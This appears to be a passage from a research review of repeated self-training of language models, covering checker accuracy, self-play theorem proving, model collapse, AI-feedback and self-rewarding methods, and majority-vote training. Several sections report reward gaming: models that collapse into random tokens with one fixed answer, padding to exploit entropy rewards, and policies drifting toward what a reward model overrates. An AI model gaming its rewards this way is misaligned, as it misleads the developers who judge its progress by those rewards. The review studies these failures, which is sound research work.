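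Feng and colleagues derive a sharper threshold for tasks with two possible answers. With unlimited data, a model trained on the accepted answers becomes perfectly accurate if the original error rate is below 1/(1 + f), where f is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, and always wrong if it is above. The threshold is 99% for a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers and 91% for one that accepts 10%. If the generator is wrong 98% of the time, its successor would be perfect with the first checker and always wrong with the second. The learner in this theory always gives the majority answer among the accepted ones. A language model that samples its answers still gives the minority answer sometimes, and later rounds can reinforce it, so the recovery from 17% to 95% does not contradict the theory.

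False acceptances do the most harm early, when right answers are rare, while false rejections matter more later. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as 1/t², where t is training time, if the checker accepts every right answer, but only as 1/t if it rejects some of them. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's grades. When nearly every answer passes, the standard deviation is small, so the few real failures have a large effect. False rejections keep the standard deviation high and weaken that effect.

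If a late generation moves on to harder questions and solves only 2% of them, it needs a checker as strict as the one the first generation needed. Rad and colleagues expect program tests to become less reliable as problems get harder, so the checker may get worse just when the loop needs a better one.

### A graph of theorems

To keep improving, a loop also needs a supply of new problems at the right difficulty. In problem-posing self-play, a proposer writes the problems and a solver attempts them. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyses this setup for formal mathematics, where a program verifies every proof. The paper calls the proposer a conjecturer and the solver a prover.

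They represent theorems as points in an infinite graph. Two theorems can be neighbours only if every prover of the kind in training has similar success rates on both. The rates may differ by at most p/2, where p is the success rate that counts as knowing a theorem. If p is 60%, a prover that knows a theorem can prove each of its neighbours at least 30% of the time.

In each round, the prover trains on theorems with known proofs until it can prove all but a small share ε of them. The conjecturer then picks random neighbours of these theorems, and the prover attempts to prove them. The theorems for which it finds a valid proof become the next training set.

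Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover knows grows exponentially if the graph is well connected and the training error is small. When the conjecturer chooses evenly among neighbours, "well connected" means that for any finite set of theorems, at least a fraction 1/κ of the links from its members lead outside the set. The training error ε must be below 1/(2κ²). After t rounds, the number of known theorems is then at least a constant times

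[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

If every theorem has four neighbours and the graph branches like a tree, at least half the links from any finite set of theorems lead outside it, so κ is 2 and ε must be below 12.5%. With ε at 5%, the bound grows by 18% per round, or about 27-fold in 20 rounds. If only a tenth of the links led outside, ε would have to be below 0.5%. An infinite square grid fails the condition because the share of links that cross a square region's border shrinks as the region grows.

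This shows that a loop could in principle keep expanding from a modest starting set, but the assumptions are strong. The proof assumes that a fixed number of examples is always enough to train the prover to the same error, however far the theorems have moved from the starting set. A real model has a fixed number of weights and may run out of capacity. The graph must also connect all theorems through small steps in difficulty, so the result doesn't cover a theorem that can't be reached through a chain of slightly easier ones. The bound applies only to how many theorems a prover can prove, so a successor could be unable to prove some that its predecessor could.

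A large number of theorems may also be worth little if most are variations on long arithmetic. Conjecturers in earlier self-play systems tended to write needlessly complicated statements. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of those the prover knows. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over two clusters has more new theorems within reach than the one whose theorems all belong to a single cluster.

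A conjecturer that moves at random can spend a long time in one cluster of theorems. Suppose each theorem has 999 neighbours in its own cluster and 4 in others. A random step leaves the cluster with probability 4/1,003, or about once in 250 steps. Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that favours a varied set of neighbours. It measures variety by where further random steps from each neighbour would lead. In the example above, this conjecturer would leave the cluster on about 80% of steps. Chen and Li prove the advantage only for a special class of regular, clustered graphs.

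### Model collapse and how checking prevents it

Without a grader, repeated training can destroy variety that the first model had. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Models trained on their predecessors' output gradually lose information about the original data, starting with rare cases.

Without a checker, answers disappear mainly because every training set is a finite sample. An answer with a probability of 2% has a 13% chance of being absent from 100 samples. If the next model learns only from those samples, the answer is lost permanently. In the simplest version of the theory, where each model exactly copies the frequencies in its sample, one answer eventually replaces all the others, and each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its initial probability. A correct answer that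 starts at 2% therefore has a 98% chance of eventually disappearing, whereas a checker would have made it more common.

Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for repeatedly fitting a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. The spread shrinks to zero with certainty, even though each estimate of the variance is correct on average, because the errors multiply. For example, a 50% overestimate followed by a 50% underestimate leaves 75% of the original variance.

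They also fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text and then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. Over nine generations, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose by 20 to 28 points from 34. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies an idealised learner that must produce new valid sentences of an unknown language after seeing examples, some of which may be its own earlier output. This recycled output makes no difference if a fixed number of examples is enough for every language under consideration, but it can make the task impossible if the number needed varies from language to language. The paper's successful algorithms work partly by discounting examples that match the learner's past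 output, much as developers try to filter machine-written text out of training data.

Checking answers is another remedy. In Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment, a network trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original amount of data, performed worse than the network that generated them. Training on only the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy.

Over many rounds, the result depends on how accurate the checker is. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that estimates the coefficients of a linear equation and a checker that accepts data points close to its own estimate. Filtering reduces random error but introduces the checker's bias, and after enough rounds the model converges to the checker's estimate. The model therefore reaches the true coefficients if that estimate is exactly right, but if it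 is slightly off, the model improves at first and then levels off or gets worse.

Yi and colleagues observed a similar pattern with a generator of handwritten digits that started from only 500 real images. In each round, a checker trained on real images kept the most realistic 10% of the generator's output for retraining. With a checker trained on 60,000 images, the generator's error score (lower is better) fell to 21.2 after 40 rounds, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With checkers trained on fewer images, improvement stopped earlier or reversed.

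## Repeated training on AI preferences

Advice, summaries and polite emails have no external checker, so developers usually train models on these tasks using preferences between answers, which an AI judge can supply. The best-known experiments ran for four rounds or fewer. Their scores usually rose, but it is harder to tell whether the answers improved as much.

### One round with a judge no better than the policy

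In 2022, Anthropic introduced AI preferences into the training of assistants with Constitutional AI. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, and a model also picks the better of two answers. Anthropic trained a reward model on a mixture of these AI preferences and human ones, then used it to train the policy. The final policy outperformed the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, but Anthropic didn't compare AI feedback directly with human feedback.

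*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) compared training on AI preferences with training on human preferences, using Google's PaLM 2 models. The policy was the extra-small version, fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. The much larger PaLM 2 L chose between pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the supervised baseline's 71% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A policy trained on human preferences was preferred to the baseline 73% of the time, but the difference between the two policies was not statistically significant.

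When the judge is much stronger than the policy, the policy's gains may simply come from knowledge transferred from the judge. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summarisation test with an extra-small judge, the same size as the policy, and the win rate was still 68%. The two models were not identical, because the judge had general instruction training and the policy had been fine-tuned on summaries. In a test on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, with the same weights. The reward for each answer was the average of the possible ratings from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time.

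The judge didn't need to be very accurate. On pairs of summaries where people had a clear preference, the extra-small judge agreed with them only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one. This fits the theory of noisy checkers, because the extra-small judge still agreed with people more than half the time.

Lee and colleagues ran only one round and compared single answers, so the gain may be sharpening. The trained policies also wrote longer answers. After a correction for length, they kept their advantage on summaries and helpful dialogue, but on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset neither AI nor human feedback produced a meaningful gain.

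### Self-rewarding over successive rounds

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to a series of models that each judge their own answers. They hoped that training would improve the models' judging as well as their answers, so that a fixed judge would no longer limit progress.

They started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset. They also gave it 1,630 examples of judging. To make these, they had a fine-tuned version of the model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the evaluations that matched the human ranking. The result was the first model in the series, M1. Each later round had five steps:

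1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of the seed data.
2. The current policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy scores each answer out of 5. It does this three times, and the average becomes the reward.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the next model on the pairs.

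DPO needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the predecessor as the reference point.

The loop relied partly on outside models. In the main experiments, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each training run. Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations, but the first is the supervised training that produced M1, so self-rewarding ran for two rounds, with 3,964 preference pairs in one and 6,942 in the other.

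| Measure | Judged by | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering: win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Answering: MT-Bench score out of 10 | GPT-4 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judging: agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | People | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length relative to M1 | – | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.34 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 compared the models' answers with each other. It preferred M2 to M1 in 55.5% of cases and M1 to M2 in 11.7%, with the rest tied. It preferred M3 to M2 in 47.7% of cases and M2 to M3 in 12.5%. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and later models again had a larger advantage over the supervised baseline.

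The evidence that judging improved is weaker. Agreement with human rankings rose by 3 points over the two self-rewarding rounds, although neither round included new judging examples. The seed data had raised agreement far more, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The test set contained only 541 answers, so chance could account for some of the later gains. The share of top-scored answers that people also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%.

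The wording of the judging prompt affected agreement with people more than either round of training did. The supervised baseline agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs when given the prompt that Yuan and colleagues chose, but on only 26.6% when given another 5-point prompt.

### Why the gains shrink

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* trains the model directly to answer better, but improves its judging only indirectly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) suggests that this makes progress stall, and adds a third role in which the model evaluates its own judgements. The model answers a prompt, judges the answer several times, then compares pairs of those judgements and picks the one it considers more accurate. DPO then trains the model on both the preferred answers and the preferred judgements.

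The experiment started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on judging examples, and ran for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. To keep answers from getting longer, the preferred answer was the shortest of those scoring near the top, and the rejected answer was the longest of those scoring near the bottom. The comparison runs used ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control. GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the win rates below are statistically adjusted for length.

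| Round | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The evidence for a stall is one small gain, 0.6 points in round four after 4.5 in round three. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 35% has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, so a single gain this small could be chance. The timing also fits the explanation poorly, because Meta-Rewarding trained the model on judgements in only the first two rounds, but most of its final advantage appeared in the fourth. Better judging early on could have helped in later rounds, but the win rates alone don't establish that.

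*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones, so the two answers in each preference pair differ less and less in quality. Suppose a policy writes seven answers with scores ranging from 1 to 4. Training on the best and the worst gives it a clear direction. If a later policy's seven answers all score close to 4, the rejected answer is nearly as good as the preferred one.

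The effect on DPO is visible in the formula for its update:

update ∝ β × (1 − σ) × [∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the policy favours the preferred answer more strongly than its predecessor did. Each ∇ term is the change in weights that would make one of the two answers more probable. If the answers are nearly the same, the terms nearly cancel and the model learns little. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The constant can differ from pair to pair, so their measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem. Over four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B, the score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

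Their remedy is to take rejected answers from the initial model whenever it wrote a worse one. They also train a temporary successor in each round and use its answers as the preferred ones if they score higher. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge, started from 6.0%:

| Round | Self-Rewarding | With rejected answers from the initial model | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
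| 1 | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 19.7% | 29.4% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 27.2% | – |
| 4 | 19.7% | 29.1% | – |

A round with both changes includes two training runs, so two of these rounds require about as much training as four of the others. Using old rejected answers accounts for most of the improvement, which supports the diagnosis. But with that change alone, the gain fell from 7.5 points in round three to 1.9 in round four, so restoring the contrast did not stop the gains from shrinking.

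Rejected answers seem to matter in general. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on its own highest-rated answers, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.0% after one round, but fell to 6.6% after four. Yuan and colleagues also found that adding only good examples didn't help.

Model size matters too. In its best round, self-rewarding raised the length-adjusted win rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.0% to 35.6%, but raised the rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model only from 3.0% to 3.4%. Small models may judge responses too poorly to improve much by training on their own judgments.

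### SPIN and its successors

SPIN needs no judge because it always ranks a reference answer above the previous model's answer, but its measured gains are modest. Li and colleagues ran three rounds of SPIN and two successors, SPACE and their own SPIF, using 50,000 dialogues from UltraChat. The table gives the average score for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

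| Round | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 65.7% | 66.7% |

Each round of SPIN improved on the last, but ordinary supervised training on the same reference answers scored 64.9%, slightly more than SPIN did after three rounds. On the two other models in the study, SPIN beat supervised training by less than 0.2 points. Most of its gain on these tests may therefore have come from the reference answers, and little from training each generation against the previous one. SPIN did better on GSM8K, where it beat supervised training by 0.6 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.2 points with Mistral-7B.

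Unlike SPIN, SPIF pulls the reward for each answer towards a fixed upper or lower target. Under SPIN, the gradient that sets the size of each update started at around 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001, while under SPIF it mostly stayed between 10 and 100. This steadier training produced larger gains, but when Li and colleagues extended SPIF to six rounds on Qwen3-4B, the average score levelled off after the third.

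SPIN can also worsen a model that has already had supervised training. In Wang and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the supervised model scored 6.3% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4o as the judge. Over four rounds of SPIN, the model scored between 3.5% and 4.7%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its unadjusted win rate was above its starting point only in the fourth round.

*Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) identifies one reason for such failures in a study of spreadsheet formulas. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result, but if the model writes one and the reference answer uses the other, SPIN treats the model's formula as wrong. If another example has the two reversed, training pushes the model in the opposite direction. Ordinary SPIN began to lose accuracy on this task after its first round.

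Xie's version runs each formula and compares its result with the reference formula's. Formulas with a wrong result get full weight in training, while correct ones in an unusual form get at most a quarter of that weight. The initial supervised model's formulas gave the right result 81.1% of the time, and this rose to 82.5%, 84.7%, 86.9% and 87.1% over four rounds. Because the training used both reference answers and an external checker, these gains are not evidence that AI preferences alone improve a model.

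The flattening in round four is also hard to interpret. For that round, Xie cut the learning rate to a fifth and raised λ, which limits the size of SPIN's steps, from 0.1 to 5. Smaller updates would produce a smaller gain even if the model had more to learn. The final model could also produce better answers than its first attempts. On 128 test cases, sampling ten formulas and voting on their results raised accuracy from 86.7% to 93.8%, a larger gain than all four rounds of training had produced on the full test.

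### Retraining the reward model on the policy's answers

Many developers keep the reward model separate from the policy and retrain it on the policy's latest answers, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy therefore influences what the reward model learns next. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this influence can make training go wrong.

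A change in the policy has two effects on its future reward. It changes how well the answers score under the current reward model, and it changes the reward model itself at the next retraining. Standard methods account only for the first effect. In a simple version of the theory, where the reward model learns to predict a numerical rating, the missing term is approximately

correction = −(predicted reward − true value) × sensitivity

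where sensitivity measures how strongly the predicted reward responds to changes in the reward model's weights. If the reward model gives an answer 8 points when its true value is 5, the correction is negative, because retraining on accurate feedback will lower the score. A policy trained with the correction would have less reason to produce that answer. Without it, training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model currently overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

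In a simulation where the true value of every action was known, the policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a small neural network trained on a buffer of only 50 recent examples. Standard training first moved towards the best point and then drifted away from it, while training with the correction settled on it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values. A larger one could make standard training work much better, so retraining does not inevitably lead to collapse.

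The language-model evidence is less conclusive. Over 500 iterations, a policy based on Llama 3.2 1B wrote eight answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward. A frozen Llama model supplied the preferences for retraining the reward model. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, a Qwen model preferred the policy trained with the correction to the standard one by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. But this version of the correction also used the frozen model's preferences to choose among the eight answers, so it had more information than standard training. A version without that advantage won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. Both results compare two ways of training, so they don't show that standard training made the policy worse than it was at the start.

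### Length, accuracy and variety

Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that M3's win rate may have benefited because its answers were more than twice as long as M1's. But length cannot fully explain self-rewarding's gains. In the length-controlled runs in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, ordinary self-rewarding gained 10 points over four rounds while its answers grew by only 3%.

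A more serious concern is that none of the judge's five scoring criteria explicitly mentions correctness. Yuan and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to award points for relevance, for covering the question, for usefulness, for being well organised and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and for expert insight. A model could score well by sounding more like a good assistant, and GPT-4 might reward the same style in the final evaluation.

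Tests with answer keys support this concern:

| Test | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 85.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
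| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

The win rate doubled while accuracy fell in both rounds on four of the five tests. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained and note that the training prompts had little to do with these tasks. That may explain why scores did not rise, but it also suggests that the training did not make the model more capable in general. Over the same two rounds, GPT-4's grades for mathematics, coding and reasoning on MT-Bench rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, so a developer relying on them would have missed the decline on GSM8K.

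Accuracy doesn't always fall. Over Wang and colleagues' four rounds of self-rewarding, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 6.0% to 19.7%. GSM8K accuracy also rose, from 53.0% to 55.0%, and the model solved about three more of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Most of these small gains in accuracy came in the first two rounds.

Training on preferences can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that standard methods greatly exaggerate majority preferences. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of people prefer one of them. With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a full update raises the odds of that answer to (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98% of the time. A second full update, starting from the updated model, would raise this to 99.97%, although 40% of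 people still prefer the other answer.

Models do not always lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for their task, and that in some model families the largest drop in variety comes from supervised training, before any preference training. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to tracking variety over repeated rounds of preference training. They found that the model's internal representations of preferred and rejected answers became steadily more alike, but they did not directly measure the range of answers the model could give.

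Standard measures of preference training, such as ranking accuracy, can miss even a severe collapse. Ranking accuracy tests whether a model gives more probability to the better of two existing answers. *ECHO* (2026) traces some collapses to a shift in the model's internal state that affects preferred and rejected answers alike. Because the training loss depends on the difference between the two, it barely penalises a shift they share, even when the shift makes one token so probable that the model can no longer write normally. Across the study's training runs, ranking accuracy on new pairs had a correlation of −0.78 with an external judge's scores, so models with higher ranking accuracy tended to write worse answers.

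## Repeated training on the model's own majority vote

Mathematics problems have definite answers, so a model can be trained on the majority vote among its own answers instead of on its judgments of its own style. Researchers can also score the results against an answer key that training never used. Short runs with voted answers have greatly increased accuracy, and one method has produced a model more accurate than the vote that supplied its first labels. In longer runs on large sets of problems, accuracy has usually declined by the end.

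### Test-time reinforcement learning

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a test's questions without using the correct answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those answers, rewarding the ones that match the label. Each pass through the questions repeats the vote, so the labels can change as the model improves. Training made 80 passes through the 30 questions of AIME 2024.

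The table gives the accuracy of single answers before and after training. AMC is an easier American mathematics competition, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
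| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Sharpening could explain gains in single-answer accuracy, but the trained models also beat the initial models' majority votes. On AMC, a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers scored more than 20 points higher than the initial model's majority vote over 16 answers. The trained 7-billion-parameter model's single answers beat its initial majority vote over 64 answers on every benchmark in the comparison, and voting among the trained model's answers raised accuracy further.

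The convergence theorem for self-voting does not rule this out, because it assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes. Here the vote became more accurate during training, so the majority must have changed from wrong to right on some questions. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to the fresh labels, since a better model produces more accurate votes. Training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others, which suggests that what the model learned from some questions helped it answer different ones.

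Their other explanation, the "Lucky Hit", is that a wrong answer still correctly earns nothing when it differs from a wrong majority vote. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's first majority votes were right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because its wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong majority vote.

This explains why wrong labels do limited damage, but not why the model improves. Suppose 11 of 64 answers agree on a wrong result, 3 are right, and the other 50 are scattered among other wrong results. The vote picks the wrong result, but 50 of the 64 rewards, or 78%, are still correct because the 50 scattered answers are rightly rejected. However, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. J, the share of right answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong ones, is 0 − 11/61, or −0.18, so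 training should lower accuracy on this question. The gains must come from questions with right labels, and from the effect that training on them has on the other questions.

Some of the improvement may also come from shorter answers rather than better mathematical ability. Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those in the middle level. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, so it probably ran out of space on many problems it could solve. After training, its answers to these problems averaged 624 tokens and it solved 71.2% of them. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

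The initial vote may have been unusually weak for the same reason. In the main results, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-answer accuracy on AMC rose from 28.6% to 48.9%. If the settings were comparable, the trained model's lead of more than 20 points over the initial vote means that the vote was hardly better than a single answer. Voting normally helps much more on mathematics, so this vote was easy to beat. Formatting is less likely to explain the gains of models that had already had extensive reinforcement learning or similar training. One of them, a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning, still rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

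### R-Zero

TTRL needs a supply of questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the model write those too. Two copies of one pretrained model become a proposer and a solver. The solver answers each proposed question 10 times, and the proposer's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. A question on which 5 of 10 answers agree earns 1, and one on which 9 agree earns 0.2. The proposer loses some of this reward if it writes near-copies of the same question. The aim is to find questions that the solver gets right about half the time, but p measures agreement and not correctness, so a badly worded question that splits the solver's answers also scores well.

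The trained proposer then writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each question 10 times, votes on the answer, and trains on the questions where 3 to 7 of its answers agree. In the next round, the proposer trains against the improved solver. The table shows the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. The figures for the largest model come from the *R-Zero* project page.

| Qwen3 base model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
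|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| 8 billion | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | – |

The first round supplied 84% of the 4-billion-parameter model's total gain and 76% of the 8-billion-parameter model's. Training the solver on questions from an untrained proposer raised the two models to 44.4 and 51.9, so some of the gain didn't depend on training the proposer. Reinforcement learning on human-labelled mathematics problems took the 4-billion-parameter model to 49.0, about the same as three rounds of R-Zero. Using R-Zero first and the labelled problems afterwards took it to 51.3, so the model could still learn from true answers after training on voted ones.

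Huang and colleagues also checked the voted labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct.

| Questions from | Untrained model's answers | Answers of the solver after round 3 | Voted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| Round 2 | 52.5% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| Round 3 | 44.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% |

The labels became less accurate because the questions became harder. The solver from round 1 got 59% of the first set right but 47% of the third. Worse labels are a plausible cause of the decline in round 4, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. A run on the same questions with GPT-4o's answers as labels would show how large that effect is.

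The final solver's single answers were also less accurate than the voted labels on all three sets, so R-Zero did not beat the vote on its own questions as TTRL had. TTRL allows more practice on each question because it returns to the same small set dozens of times, while R-Zero writes a new set each round.

### Training for hundreds of steps

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared training on voted answers with training on true ones in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on AIME and AMC problems outside those sets. Peak accuracy with voted answers was roughly double the model's initial accuracy for all three training sets. For two of them, MATH and past AIME problems, it matched the peak accuracy with true answers.

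The third set was DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did in training on true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The peak was about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. Training on majority votes for MATH also ended in collapse when it continued for more than two passes through the problems.

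The collapsed model responded to every question with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer. This earns the maximum reward because every sampled answer matches the majority. The drift penalty was too weak to prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set β, the penalty's weight, to 0.001. In the standard objective, if the model always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in a billion attempts, the penalty is 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or about 0.02, against a reward of 1.

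The reward for matching the majority vote jumped just as accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have mistaken the collapse for success. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. This keeps the best model but does not allow the repeated training to continue.

He et al. found the same pattern with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Early on, training on votes matched or beat training on true answers on three competition tests, but accuracy then fell while the vote reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers per question, the batch size and the drift penalty, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems.

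How soon collapse happens depends heavily on the starting model. When trained on votes from the same problems, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a Qwen model of the same size that had trained on R1's reasoning did not collapse during the run. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from training on true answers. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as an inexpensive test of which models are worth training.

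### Five rewards and how they fail

Training can also use the model's own confidence as the reward instead of a majority vote. He et al. tuned and compared five self-generated rewards on the same model and problems.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from an even spread | Slow decline |
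| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Little average spread in the next-token predictions | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The probability reward favours short responses because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. The entropy rewards average over tokens instead, which removes the penalty for length but lets the model gain reward by padding. Adding ninety tokens of predictable repetition to a response with ten uncertain tokens can lower its average uncertainty tenfold. Voting depends only on the final answer, so neither shortening nor padding a response helps, and training with it got through the first pass over the problems without collapsing. This more robust reward delayed the collapse, but the longer runs show that it didn't prevent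 it.

Letting the model check its answers worked better on one task, Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. He et al. had 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models judge their own expressions. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the policy had found wrong expressions that it judged correct, but their accuracy then recovered and true performance kept rising. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one, so the theory of the generation-verification gap predicts that self-grading should do well here.

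Several papers try to correct the vote itself. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of error. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may favour another answer by chance. Drawing more samples fixes only the second kind. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the vote on each problem and how often the lead changes, so that training can be adjusted before the correct answer disappears. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to letting the current policy supply its own reward, and reports more stable training when the two are separated. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to overturn popular wrong answers, which adds information that the vote did not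 contain.

### Single problems and small sets

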